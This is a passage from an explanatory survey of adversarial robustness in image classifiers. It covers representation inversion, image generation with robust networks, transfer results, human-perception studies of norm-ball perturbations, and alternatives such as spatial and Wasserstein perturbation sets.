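With a standard network, the altered image x₁ + δ usually still looked like x₁, even though its representation was almost the same as that of x₂. The final layer acts only on the representation, so it cannot reliably distinguish the altered image from x₂. With a robust network, the altered image came to look like x₂, with the same recognisable content, though it was not an exact copy. This held for different starting photographs.

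Researchers call this procedure representation inversion. Earlier versions needed an added assumption about what natural images look like, or a second network trained to do the inversion, but Engstrom and colleagues used neither. They also ran the search from random noise, so that none of the recovered content could come from the starting image. R(x) has far fewer entries than the image, so many different images must share each representation, and the inversion is only approximate.

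One might think that this result follows directly from the training, because a robust network's output should hardly change within the ball. Engstrom and colleagues therefore repeated the search with a limit on the size of the change:

min over ‖δ‖₂ ≤ r of ‖R(x₁ + δ) − R(x₂)‖₂ / ‖R(x₂)‖₂

They increased r and recorded how close the two representations could get. A small r was enough for a close match in a standard network, but in a robust network the representations stayed far apart until r was much larger than the training radius of 3. Adversarial training had therefore changed the network's behaviour far outside the training ball. But the search is a form of PGD, so it may have missed closer matches, just as a weak attack can miss adversarial examples. Even when r was too small for a good match, the altered images showed some recognisable features of x₂.

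Starting from noise, the search also used the networks trained on Restricted ImageNet to recover images from ImageNet classes outside the nine groups they were trained to classify, as well as structured random patterns. The argument about shared invariances does not predict this. Training on Δ teaches a network what to ignore, and a network that sorts animals into nine groups does not need to retain the appearance of other objects, yet the robust representation retains much of it.

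Inversion also makes it possible to blend two images by their features. For a number λ between 0 and 1, Engstrom and colleagues searched for the image x that solves

min over x of ‖λR(x₁) + (1 − λ)R(x₂) − R(x)‖₂

Moving λ from 1 to 0 in small steps gives a sequence of images from x₁ to x₂. Averaging the pixels of two photographs leaves both faintly visible. The robust network's intermediate images did not have this defect and looked plausible, while a standard network's looked much like the pixel averages from which the search had started. The robust network's method works for any two images, whereas generative adversarial networks (GANs), which learn to produce images that a second network cannot distinguish from real ones, can interpolate only between images they can generate.

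### Visualising and adding single features

Tsipras and colleagues had already noticed that a robust model's gradients with respect to the pixels show edges and other structure that people recognise, while a standard model's look like noise. Researchers have since proposed several explanations for these perceptually aligned gradients. Engstrom and colleagues used the gradients to visualise single entries of the representation. They started from an image x₀, which could be a photograph or noise, and changed it to make the i-th entry as large as possible:

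max over δ of R(x₀ + δ)ᵢ

In a standard network, this usually produces an image that looks meaningless or much like the starting image. To get clearer images, earlier researchers had added constraints, such as randomly shifting or rotating the image during the search. But this makes it hard to tell how much of the final image comes from the network and how much from the constraints.

Engstrom and colleagues got recognisable patterns from robust networks without any such constraints. For each entry they examined, different starting images led to the same kind of pattern. The test photographs with the highest values for that entry also contained the pattern, so it was not just an artefact of the search. Mądry concluded in his slides that developers have to address interpretability during training instead of trying to explain a finished model.

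The same search can add a feature to a photograph. Engstrom and colleagues started from a photograph and changed it to increase one entry of its representation, stopping as soon as that entry was larger than all the others. Stopping early preserved most of the original content. Increasing one entry added stripes to whatever was in the picture, and increasing another added red limbs.

### Making images with a classifier

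Santurkar and colleagues used the same property to generate images by attacking a robust classifier. They built on another observation by Tsipras and colleagues, who had attacked robust networks with perturbations much larger than those used in training. The adversarial examples often looked like real members of the wrong class, whereas those for standard models looked like noisy versions of the original.

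To make an image of class y, Santurkar and colleagues drew a random starting image x₀ and used PGD to solve

min over ‖x′ − x₀‖₂ ≤ ε of L(x′, y)

They drew the starting image x₀ from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as the pixels of real images in class y. Each search therefore starts from a different image with roughly the right colours in the right places. PGD then adds the features that raise the classifier's score for class y.

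They compared the results with those of BigGAN, a leading GAN at the time, on two measures. The Inception Score is high when a separate classifier labels each image confidently and the labels vary from image to image. On ImageNet, the robust classifier's images scored 259.0, BigGAN's 233.1 and real photographs 331.9, although BigGAN's images had a slightly higher resolution. On CIFAR-10, BigGAN scored 9.22 and the robust classifier 7.5. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) measures how much the generated images as a whole differ from real ones, so lower is better. On ImageNet, the robust classifier's FID was 36.0 and BigGAN's was 7.4.

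Santurkar and colleagues explained that the two measures disagree because their images are in effect adversarial examples. Such examples often transfer to other networks, so the network that computes the Inception Score may label the images with unwarranted confidence. The score of 259.0 is therefore weak evidence that the images look realistic to people. A reviewer for NeurIPS 2019, which accepted the work, said that a number of the images were very noisy and that some seemed to blend several pictures. The result is still surprising for a network trained only to classify, especially one with just 45% accuracy on ImageNet.

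With small changes to the objective, robust classifiers could do several other tasks. To fill in a missing part of a photograph x, Santurkar and colleagues solved

min over x′ of L(x′, y) + λ‖(x − x′) ⊙ (1 − m)‖₂

Here m is 1 for missing pixels and 0 elsewhere, ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, and λ sets the penalty for changing the intact part. The method needs the label y, but the classifier can usually predict it from the damaged image. They turned photographs of horses into zebras by training a robust classifier on the two classes and then changing the photographs to raise its zebra score. They also turned sketches into realistic pictures, and let a user paint a chosen feature, such as grass or sky, onto part of an image by changing that part to increase one entry of R(x).

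For super-resolution, the task of adding detail to a low-resolution image, they could compare the output with the original photographs. They reduced images from Restricted ImageNet eightfold and enlarged them again. The robust classifier scored 21.53 on peak signal-to-noise ratio, a logarithmic measure of pixel accuracy, compared with 21.30 for bicubic interpolation, a standard way of enlarging images. The difference is only about 5% less squared error. The robust classifier's images looked much sharper, particularly in the parts that identify the class, but sharpness does little to raise this score.

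### Transfer to other tasks

Transfer learning, in which a developer adapts a network trained on a large dataset to a smaller one, tests the features numerically rather than by anyone's impression of a picture. In *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found that robust networks transferred better than standard ones on most of the 12 classification datasets they tried. This was surprising because robust networks are less accurate on ImageNet, and networks with higher ImageNet accuracy usually transfer better.

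They adapted the networks in two ways. In fixed-feature transfer, they kept the network as it was and trained only a new linear classifier on R(x). In full-network transfer, they started from the network and updated all its weights. The table shows the accuracy for six of the datasets.

| Dataset | Fixed-feature, robust | Fixed-feature, standard | Full-network, robust | Full-network, standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
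| CIFAR-10 | 95.50% | 81.29% | 98.70% | 97.72% |
| CIFAR-100 | 81.16% | 60.08% | 89.22% | 86.20% |
| Aircraft | 44.24% | 38.52% | 86.26% | 86.19% |
| Food | 69.32% | 65.73% | 89.10% | 88.61% |
| Flowers | 92.05% | 91.83% | 96.94% | 97.13% |
| Pets | 92.08% | 91.92% | 94.36% | 94.43% |

In fixed-feature transfer, the robust networks had higher average accuracy than the standard networks on each of the 12 datasets. The mean advantage was about five percentage points, but less than three without CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. In full-network transfer, the mean advantage was below one point, probably because retraining every weight lets a standard network replace its less useful features. Salman and colleagues also used the networks as starting points for detecting and outlining objects, and the best robust network beat the standard one on every task.

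These comparisons use the best radius ε for each dataset. Trying many radii gives the robust networks more chances to do well by luck, so Salman and colleagues chose ε with one set of random seeds and measured accuracy with another. They think robustness and ImageNet accuracy each improve transfer, although raising one usually lowers the other. As evidence, they trained six architectures with ε fixed at 3 and found that those with higher ImageNet accuracy also transferred better to CIFAR-10.

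The best radius ε was 3 for CIFAR-10 and 1 for CIFAR-100, but about ten times smaller for the other datasets. Salman and colleagues suspected that datasets with finer distinctions need a smaller radius, because a network trained with a large one ignores fine detail. CIFAR images are so small that enlarging them for an ImageNet network spreads each original pixel over many new ones. When Salman and colleagues reduced all the datasets to the same small size before enlarging them, the effect of ε became much more similar across datasets.

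It is difficult to treat one norm ball as a model of what people ignore, because the details people ignore depend on the task. A person can attend to small details when telling two aircraft apart and disregard them when looking at a blurry picture of a ship, but a robust network has one radius, fixed during training. The transfer results show only that robust features are useful for other tasks, and these need not be the features people use. Salman and colleagues left open why robust networks transfer well.

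### Later uses, to 2026

Other papers continued to use robust classifiers to generate images. *MAGIC* (2022) uses a "quasi-robust" classifier, trained with a small ε so that it stays accurate, and also mentions using robust networks to remove noise, transfer style between images and detect anomalies. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) applies the idea to diffusion models, which generate an image by gradually removing noise. A classifier's gradients can steer this process towards a chosen class, and using a robust classifier produced better images than using a standard one.

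In *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching*, Bojan, Sellam and colleagues (2026) used an adversarially trained classifier to correct a flow-matching model, which turns noise into an image by following a learned path. They ran the model backwards from real images and trained the classifier to distinguish the intermediate stages of these reversed paths from those of ordinary generation. They then used the classifier's gradients to move new samples towards the stages that lead to real images. They used adversarial training to keep these gradients stable and meaningful. The classifier did not need to share any features with people, because its two classes are not categories that people use.

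Human perception matters more for counterfactual explanations, which show how an image would have to change for a classifier to give a different answer. If the classifier labels an image "cat", a useful explanation of what would make it answer "dog" might change the ears and muzzle. But a search for the smallest change in pixel values will probably return an adversarial example, which does not help a person understand the decision. The result therefore depends on how one measures the size of a change.

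Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics*, measure distance between images with several layers of a robust ResNet-50. They start with a path of generated images from the original to an example of the target class, and shorten it by minimising the squared changes in the robust network's activations from one image to the next. They then let the endpoint move towards the original, as long as the classifier under study still assigns the endpoint to the target class. The method uses the robust network only to measure distance, so it can explain standard classifiers.

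On photographs of animal faces, Zaher and colleagues achieved an FID of 8.3, compared with 12.7 for the next best method. On a variant of FID that uses a robust network, the scores were 9.1 and 28.3. They consider the robust version more trustworthy because adversarial changes can distort the ordinary one. However, both their method and this variant rely on robust networks, so a good score may partly reflect agreement between such networks. They collected no new human judgements and relied on earlier research for the claim that robust features align with human perception.

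### The objection from 2020

That earlier research contained little direct evidence about people. In their review of the field, *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020) pointed out that the case for human alignment was based mostly on visualisations of what robust networks had learned. They knew of no formal validation. Tsipras and colleagues had called their own experiments on gradients "only exploratory".

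Engstrom et al. and Santurkar et al. tried to avoid picking flattering examples by showing randomly selected images. But the researchers judged for themselves whether the pictures were recognisable, and didn't measure how often other people would agree. A recognisable picture of a feature also doesn't establish that people rely on that feature when they classify images. Stripes are easy to recognise, for example, but a network might give them far more weight than a person would.

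Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues still thought robust models seemed more human-aligned than standard ones, but they warned that a network can also learn very robust features that people do not use. They called for extensive psychophysics experiments, which measure how people respond to controlled stimuli, and for a rigorous definition of human alignment grounded in neuroscience.

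## Where small norm balls disagree with human judgement, 2018 to 2024

The argument for robust training as a prior depends on people ignoring every change in the perturbation set. From 2018 on, several groups compared norm balls with human judgement and found that the balls leave out many changes that people ignore, such as a slight shift of the whole picture. They also found that a large enough ball includes changes that affect human judgement, such as a stroke that turns one digit into another.

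### Both mismatches in an 8×8 image

An image of 8 by 8 pixels can show vertical stripes one pixel wide, alternating between black (0) and white (1). Shifting the pattern one pixel to the right turns every black pixel white and every white pixel black, so all 64 values change by 1 and the ℓ2 distance is √64 = 8. A person still sees the same stripes. Adding a bar of three white pixels across the middle of a blocky 0 on the same grid turns it into an 8, but the ℓ2 distance is only √3 ≈ 1.7.

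No radius handles both cases correctly. The shift has distance 8, the largest possible between two images on this grid, so a ball that includes it includes every image, and a model robust across that ball would give every image the same answer. A radius below 1.7 excludes the extra bar, but it also excludes the shift, so the model does not learn to ignore shifts. The ℓ∞ norm cannot separate the two cases, because both changes have size 1.

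Photographs are smoother than one-pixel stripes, but a small shift and rotation can still produce a large ℓp distance. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, measured two CIFAR-10 photographs that other researchers had slightly shifted and rotated to fool a classifier. The dog and horse were still recognisable, but the classifier labelled them "cat" and "truck" respectively. Both altered images were at least 15.83 from their originals in ℓ2 and at least 0.87 in ℓ∞, about thirty times the standard CIFAR-10 radii of 0.5 and 8/255.

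Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, pointed out that raising ε does not make a norm ball match human judgement, because images at the same distance from an original can look almost identical to it or obviously different. Whether people notice a change also depends on how long they look and whether they are trying to find one, so there is no single set of unnoticeable changes.

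Gilmer and colleagues objected mainly on security grounds: they looked for a real system that an attacker could only attack with undetectable changes, and found no compelling example. Someone illegally streaming a boxing match can crop the picture to get past a copyright filter, because the viewers don't mind, and someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over. Their remarks on perception count against robust training as a way to shape features, but their security objection does not, because they explicitly left aside research with other aims, such as imitating biology.

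Some norms match human judgement less well than others. In *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, Goodfellow (2018) looked for handwritten digits of different classes that are close together, and found a 3 and a 7 that differ in only 63 pixels. He showed that the ℓ0 norm (which counts changed pixels), the ℓ1 norm and the ℓ2 norm can all place such pairs closer together than a digit and a noisy copy of itself. The ℓ∞ norm did better in his example because two clean digits of different classes usually differ by almost the full brightness range in at least one pixel.

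### How people label images inside the ball

Sharif and colleagues also tested whether images that are close in a norm look alike to people. They recruited 399 people online and asked them to choose one of ten labels for each image. One group saw unaltered images, another saw ordinary adversarial examples, and a third saw images at a similar distance from the originals that the researchers had designed to mislead people as well as the network. To make the third group's images for ℓ0, a team member edited digits by hand. For the other two norms, an algorithm searched for changes that reduced a standard measure of structural similarity.

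| Norm and distance | Unaltered | Ordinary adversarial | Designed to mislead people |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0, about 4.5% of pixels (digits) | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| ℓ2, 6 (CIFAR-10) | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| ℓ∞, 0.1 (CIFAR-10) | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The result is clearest for digits. People were confident in their wrong answers, so the edits had turned the digits into other digits. On CIFAR-10, their confidence and accuracy both dropped, which suggests that many of the images had become unclear rather than changed class. The CIFAR-10 distances are also large, at twelve times the standard ℓ2 radius and about three times the standard ℓ∞ radius. Sharif and colleagues acknowledged that it may be impossible to fool people with smaller changes.

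A norm that measured visibility would give about the same size to all changes that people can only just notice. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) reports a behavioural experiment in which the sizes of such changes varied considerably even under the ℓ3 norm, which came closest. Structural similarity and distances between network representations did not match people's judgements either. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) also concludes that no single norm can account for all of people's similarity judgements.

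### Invariance-based errors

A model can also fail by keeping its answer when the answer should change. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) used the term "invariance-based adversarial examples" for inputs that cause this failure. They built a network that can run backwards and whose output has as many numbers as its input. Only the first few outputs, one per class, determine the label. They took these outputs from one photograph and the remaining outputs from another, then ran the network backwards to get an image. The image looked like the second photograph, but the network gave it exactly the same probabilities as the first across all 1,000 ImageNet classes. A gradient-based search produced similar examples for an ordinary ResNet-152.

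These networks had no adversarial training. Jacobsen and colleagues blamed the usual training loss, which does not train a network to use all the evidence about a class once a few features predict it well. They also set no limit on the size of their changes to an image, which makes this failure hard to tell apart from ordinary misclassification. If a model mistakes some 3 for an 8, one can call that 3 an altered version of any correctly classified 8.

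Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, therefore considered only changes inside the norm ball. For an image x with label y, they defined the smallest change that makes people see another class:

ε*(x) = min{‖δ‖ : people give x + δ a label other than y}

Let ε*(x) be the distance from an image x to the nearest image that people put in another class, leaving out images that people cannot label. If the radius ε is larger than ε*(x), the ball around x contains an image x* from another class, so a model that gives one answer throughout the ball must be wrong at x or at x*. Robust training uses x's label for both, which pushes the model towards an error at x*, and a standard robustness test counts that error as a correct answer. If ε is smaller than ε*(x), the model can avoid this error but may still fail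 on changes larger than ε that people ignore, such as shifting the image by one pixel.

A distance would avoid both failures if it placed every image closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class. Tramèr and colleagues proved that finding such a distance is as hard as solving the classification task. Given the distance and one labelled image per class, one could classify any new image correctly by giving it the label of the nearest labelled image. No one can therefore expect to specify the perturbation set completely before solving the classification task it is meant to help with, although an imperfect distance might still be much better than a norm.

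### Changing handwritten digits

Tramèr and colleagues tested this on MNIST because it was the only image dataset on which researchers had trained models robust to large changes. To alter a digit x, their algorithm searched the training images of other classes for the one closest to x, after trying small rotations and shifts. For ℓ∞, it then moved x towards that image as far as ε allowed. For ℓ0, it grouped the pixels that differed between the two images into clusters and looked for a few clusters that were enough to change the digit. They made 100 images this way for each setting. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the limit.

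Forty people then labelled a mix of altered and unaltered digits. An alteration succeeded if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label.

| Alteration | Success rate |
|---|---|
| ℓ0, automated (about 26 pixels on average) | 55% |
| ℓ∞, ε = 0.3, automated | 21% |
| ℓ∞, ε = 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| ℓ∞, ε = 0.4, automated | 37% |
| ℓ∞, ε = 0.4, by hand | 88% |

Researchers had been training and testing models at both ℓ∞ radii, so their perturbation sets contained images that people would label differently from the originals. On the successful alterations at ε = 0.3, an ordinary network agreed with the new human labels 33% of the time, while a network adversarially trained at that radius never did. This comparison rests on few images because most alterations at ε = 0.3 failed, but all the robust models agreed with people less often than the ordinary network did, on the ℓ0 alterations and at both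 ℓ∞ radii.

The most striking case is a model proven to give the correct test label for at least 87% of MNIST test images under any ℓ∞ change up to 0.4. On the 100 images altered automatically by that amount, the model gave the original label 96% of the time but matched the human labels only 63% of the time. On the images altered by hand, it matched the human labels 12% of the time, about as often as guessing would. The proof is correct, but it concerns the original labels, which are no longer right for many of the altered images.

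Adversarial training increases these errors even at radii well below 0.4. Jacobsen (2019) had already reported, in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, that robust classifiers are more vulnerable to them than undefended ones. Tramèr and colleagues then trained networks at radii from 0 to 0.4 and found that agreement with people on the altered digits fell as the training radius grew. Even networks trained with radii below 0.1 agreed with people less often than an undefended one. The unwanted invariance extends well past the training radius, although robustness stops soon after it. A radius that contains no label changes therefore makes the robust objective consistent with human labels but does not fully prevent the harm.

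### Robust features that people do not use

A model can ignore changes that matter to people and still classify ordinary test digits well. Tramèr and colleagues attributed this to features that are robust and predictive in the dataset but do not help define the class. On MNIST, for example, the number of bright pixels predicts the class 8 fairly well and survives ℓ∞ changes of 0.4, but it is not what makes a digit an 8. MNIST digits are centred and nearly black and white, so the dataset lacks the unusual images on which such a feature would fail.

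They also constructed an artificial task where this happens. Feature x₁ is +½ or −½, and its sign is the label people give. Feature x₂ is +1 or −1 and in general matches the label barely more often than chance, say 50.5% of the time, but in the cleaned-up dataset on which developers train and test models, it happens to match 99% of the time. An attacker with ε = 0.6 can move x₁ from 0.5 to −0.1, reversing its sign, but can only move x₂ from 1 to 0.4. Robust training will therefore favour x₂, the feature that people ignore, and robust accuracy on the dataset will be 99%.

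This is a problem for the 2019 proposal because, although robust training removes the non-robust features that people do not see, training with a large ball can also move the model away from the features people use and towards more robust ones that happen to work on the dataset. Tramèr and colleagues found that more data augmentation helps somewhat. When they let the adversary rotate and shift each digit before adding the ℓ∞ change, the resulting networks agreed with people more often, but networks trained with large radii still did worse than an undefended network.

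This result is compatible with the earlier, seemingly opposite finding by Engstrom and colleagues that images with similar representations look more alike for robust networks than for standard ones. The two results concern different parts of the network. A robust network may represent a 3 and the 5 made from it quite differently, while its final layer still labels both "3".

Tramèr and colleagues gave examples for photographs but did not test them in a human study. In one ImageNet photograph, pasting a pineapple over a goldfinch changed the image by an ℓ2 distance of 19, while random noise of the same size was imperceptible. However, that distance is about six times the radius of 3 that Engstrom and colleagues used. On CIFAR-10, some defences aimed at an ℓ∞ radius of 32/255, at which Tsipras and colleagues had already turned images of one class into another. It remained unclear whether the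 standard radius of 8/255 is small enough to prevent such changes.

### A predicted ceiling on CIFAR-10

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, asked why the best robust accuracy at that radius was only about 71%, when accuracy on unaltered images was close to 100%. They first considered whether the models were just too small. They adversarially trained networks with 6 to 316 million weights on up to 100 million synthetic images, and fitted a scaling law, a formula that predicts the loss from the size of the model and the dataset. For synthetic images as good as real ones, it is

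L(N, D) = 6.69/N^0.24 + 9.89/D^0.23 + 0.48

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images, and L combines the losses on unaltered and attacked images. The first two terms shrink towards zero as the model and dataset grow. The constant 0.48 remains.

To convert loss to accuracy under attack, they fitted a straight line to their results:

accuracy ≈ 1.2575 − 0.7496 × L

With 316 million weights and 100 million images, the two formulas give an accuracy of about 74%. Using ten times as many of each, which takes a hundred times the computation, raises it to about 81%. As both numbers grow without limit, the accuracy approaches 1.2575 − 0.7496 × 0.48, or about 90%. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that getting close to this limit would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best processors of the time.

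The ceiling is less certain than the trend. No generator produced images as good as real ones, and with one of the best available the constant was 0.56, which lowers the ceiling to about 84%. Another formula that fitted the runs well had a constant of 0.52, which puts the ceiling at about 87%. These estimates also assume that the straight line holds far beyond the accuracies anyone had reached. But all the versions predict that robust accuracy will level off well below 100%.

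The fits also showed that earlier models were too large for the amount of data they were trained on. Bartoldson and colleagues corrected this, used more computation, and reached 73.71% accuracy against AutoAttack, a record at the time.

### People and the attacked photographs

AutoAttack fooled this model on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the research team and the language model GPT-4 labelled these attacked images and rated their confidence. The three people later labelled the unaltered versions too, and were on average 25% less accurate on the attacked ones. Assuming they would classify the other 7,371 images correctly, their accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%.

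Bartoldson and colleagues called an attacked image valid if at least two of the four people labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid, meaning they no longer showed the labelled class. For 39% of these, the model and a majority of people gave the same wrong answer. Such an image might be labelled "horse" but look like a dog. The rest were too unclear to label.

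The human figure of 90.46% is probably so close to the predicted ceiling of 90% partly by luck, because the ceiling depends heavily on the choice of formula. The human study is also small, and its participants worked on the project. They must have mislabelled a fair number of the unaltered photographs too, so some of their errors come from the blurry 32-pixel images rather than the attack. On the other hand, the attack was aimed at the network, and a search for changes that mislead people could well find more of them. Later experiments with human observers measured how small such changes can be.

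### Should robust accuracy reach 100%?

For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, a model with 100% robust accuracy seems unable to match human judgement. It would give the original label to every image in every ball, including images that people confidently assign to another class, and so make invariance-based errors. The study found about 280 clear cases of this sort, nearly 3% of the test set. Another 4% or so are unclear and have no right answer. A model that judged all these images exactly as people do would have a robust accuracy in the low nineties of percent.

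Bartoldson and colleagues proposed removing the invalid images from the benchmark. Doing so raises their model's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49% and the estimated human accuracy from 90.46% to 96.46%. This makes the comparison with people fairer, but AutoAttack produces different images for each model, so researchers would have to repeat the human check for each new model or accept an approximate list of invalid images.

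The same numbers also provide the best defence of the norm ball. Of the 2,629 attacked images that the model got wrong, 1,902 still recognisably showed the labelled class. Those errors are failures of the model, even if the norm ball is a poor description of human vision. Invalid images are also unlikely to explain most of the best model's errors in Bunzel's later survey.

Norm balls also remain precise and easy to compare across papers, unlike "changes that people ignore". But a norm specifies little about the change itself. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, capped the change ℓ1 attacks could make to any single pixel value at 32/255 and kept the total budget the same. The attacks kept a median of 97% of their success, while the largest change to any value typically fell by 80%. Two attacks with the same ℓ1 budget can therefore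 alter an image in very different ways.

These advantages make small balls a good minimum test but not a good model of what people ignore. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues found in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) that passing the test does not make a model's judgements human. A smaller radius removes label changes from the set, but also removes more of the changes that people ignore. No radius makes a ball include a one-pixel shift while excluding a small stroke. That requires a set with a different shape, and researchers have proposed several.

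## Perturbation sets proposed in place of norm balls, 2017 to 2026

A replacement for the norm ball has to match human judgement better and allow a fast search for the worst-case perturbation, because adversarial training repeats that search at every update. Researchers have tried geometric transformations, other distances between images, combinations of balls, and sets learned from data.

### Rotations and translations

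The most direct approach is to name the transformations that people ignore. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, let the adversary rotate an image by up to 30° and shift it by roughly 10% of its width in each direction, which is 3 pixels on CIFAR-10 and 24 on ImageNet. With the centre of the image as the origin, the pixel at (u, v) moves to

(u cos θ − v sin θ + a, u sin θ + v cos θ + b)

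where θ is the angle and a and b are the shifts. The adversary controls only these three numbers, compared with 3,072 in a norm ball on CIFAR-10.

Gradient search works poorly on these transformations, even though there are only three numbers to choose. The transformation is differentiable, so Engstrom and colleagues could run 200 steps of PGD on θ, a and b. They compared this with trying ten random transformations and with searching a full grid of 5 × 5 × 31 = 775 transformations. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network with 92.6% accuracy on unaltered images still had 62.7% accuracy under PGD, but only 20.1% under the worst of ten random transformations and 2.8% under the grid search. When they plotted the loss against the angle and the shift, they found many low peaks where a gradient search gets stuck. On handwritten digits they also found large flat regions, where the gradient gives no direction.

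Training with a grid search would take hundreds of times as long as ordinary training, so Engstrom and colleagues drew ten random transformations of each image and trained on the one with the highest loss. This needs ten forward passes but only one backward pass, so it takes about six times as long as ordinary training. The table compares this method with ordinary training, ℓ∞ adversarial training, and training on one random transformation per image.

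| Training | CIFAR-10, unaltered | CIFAR-10, grid attack | ImageNet, unaltered | ImageNet, grid attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.6% | 2.8% | 76.0% | 31.4% |
| ℓ∞ ball | 80.2% | 6.0% | not tested | not tested |
| One random transformation | 90.0% | 58.9% | 66.0% | 32.9% |
| Worst of ten | 91.3% | 69.2% | 76.1% | 52.8% |

Training on the worst of ten random transformations of each image lowers accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images by about one percentage point and does not lower it on ImageNet. Adversarial training therefore does not always cause the large accuracy losses seen with norm balls. Engstrom and colleagues raised the grid results further, to 82% on CIFAR-10 and 56% on ImageNet, by taking a vote among the network's predictions for several random transformations of each test image.

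Robustness to ℓ∞ perturbations hardly helped against rotations and shifts. On handwritten digits, the ℓ∞-robust network was less accurate under the grid attack than the ordinary network (1.2% versus 26.0%). When the adversary combined an ℓ∞ perturbation with a rotation and a shift, the total loss of accuracy was roughly the sum of the separate losses.

The main weakness of this set is that it contains only two kinds of change, and a network trained on it may not learn even those as people do. Rotating a picture leaves empty corners, which Engstrom and colleagues filled with black. Networks trained with black corners did much worse when the corners contained a mirror image of the picture instead, and vice versa, though the difference would hardly matter to people. Engstrom and colleagues also assumed, without testing observers, that people see the rotated images as similar to the originals.

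### Wasserstein balls

A more general idea is to keep the ball but change the distance. Wong, Schmidt and Kolter (2019), in *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations*, treated the brightness of an image as a quantity of material, spread over the pixels, that the adversary can move around. Let x and x′ be two images, each scaled so that its pixel values sum to 1. The Wasserstein distance is the least work needed to turn one into the other:

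W(x, x′) = min over Π ≥ 0 of Σ Πᵢⱼ Cᵢⱼ, where row i of Π sums to xᵢ and column j sums to x′ⱼ

Here Πᵢⱼ is the amount of brightness that moves from pixel i to pixel j, and Cᵢⱼ is the distance between the two pixels. A ball of radius 0.1 lets the adversary move 10% of the brightness by one pixel, or 5% by two pixels.

Shifting a whole picture by one pixel has a Wasserstein distance of exactly 1, as long as nothing crosses the border. For the one-pixel stripes, the ℓ2 distance of the same shift was the largest possible on the grid, so the new distance treats shifts far more sensibly. But it does not solve the problem of the extra stroke. Suppose a white 0 on a black background is an outline 5 pixels wide and 7 high, which makes 20 white pixels. Adding a bar of three pixels turns it into an 8, and dimming the whole 8 by 13% keeps the total brightness the same. The adversary has to move 3/23 of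 the brightness, and no part of it by more than about 4.24 pixels, so the distance is at most

3/23 × 4.24 ≈ 0.55

In Wasserstein distance, the 0 is closer to the 8 than to a copy of itself shifted by one pixel, so any Wasserstein ball around the 0 that includes the shifted copy also includes the 8.

Searching this ball is harder than searching a norm ball. After each gradient step, PGD has to find the nearest image inside the ball, and so must solve for the whole plan Π, which has billions of entries for an ImageNet photograph. To approximate the solution, Wong and colleagues allowed brightness to move only within a 5 by 5 square around its starting pixel and added a term that favours spreading the brightness over many routes. This term lets an algorithm similar to the Sinkhorn iteration, which rescales the rows and columns of a matrix in turn, find a solution quickly. The solution always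 lies inside the ball but may not be the nearest point.

At radius 0.1, this attack reduced an ordinary CIFAR-10 network from 94.7% accuracy to 3%. Adversarial training raised accuracy under attack to 76%, with 80.7% on unaltered images. A network from their earlier work, trained to be provably robust in a small ℓ∞ ball, fell only from 66% to 61%.

Two later papers found that the attack was too weak for these robust accuracy figures to be reliable. Wu, Wang and Yu (2020), in *Stronger and Faster Wasserstein Adversarial Attacks*, first tested the projection on random data. For a ball of radius 0.5, the approximate method returned points between 0.27 and 0.44 from the centre, although the correct projection lies on the boundary. PGD with small steps therefore kept moving back towards the original image. They replaced the approximation with an exact projection, which needs only a bisection search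 over one number. At radius 0.005, their attack reduced a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 3.4%, whereas the old attack left it at 65.6%. Training against a faster version of the new attack gave 56.8% robust accuracy at that radius, compared with 41.2% from training against the old one.

Hu, Salman and colleagues (2020), in *Improved Image Wasserstein Attacks and Defenses*, also found faults in the definition. Because Wong and colleagues scaled both images to the same total brightness, a dimmed copy of an image is at distance 0 from the original. When Hu and colleagues divided the brightness of handwritten digits by 30, the supposedly robust network misclassified 86% of them. Clipping pixel values at 1 after the projection can also push an image back out of the ball, by 50% of the radius on average with a strong attack. Their corrected set contains only images with legal pixel values and the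 same total brightness as the original. Their attack, which takes larger steps and follows the gradient's values instead of only its signs, reduced the accuracy of the earlier robust CIFAR-10 network from 82% to 20% at one of the radii they tried.

Hu and colleagues then tested whether a network trained on the corrected set is any better with the changes that had motivated it.

| Change to CIFAR-10 images | Ordinary network | Wasserstein-robust network |
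|---|---|---|
| None | 94.8% | 84.4% |
| Shift by 20% of the width | 93.6% | 81.7% |
| Rotation by 10° | 86.6% | 81.3% |
| Rotation by 20° | 64.1% | 70.6% |
| Blur, 3 pixels wide | 35.1% | 69.5% |
| Blur, 7 pixels wide | 15.4% | 24.7% |

They considered the training effective only against blur, although the robust network also did somewhat better at the largest rotation. On handwritten digits, it did worse than the ordinary network in almost every test. They blamed the small radius at which anyone could achieve robustness. Shifting a picture by several pixels means a distance of several units, and the 5 by 5 squares rule out shifts of more than two pixels.

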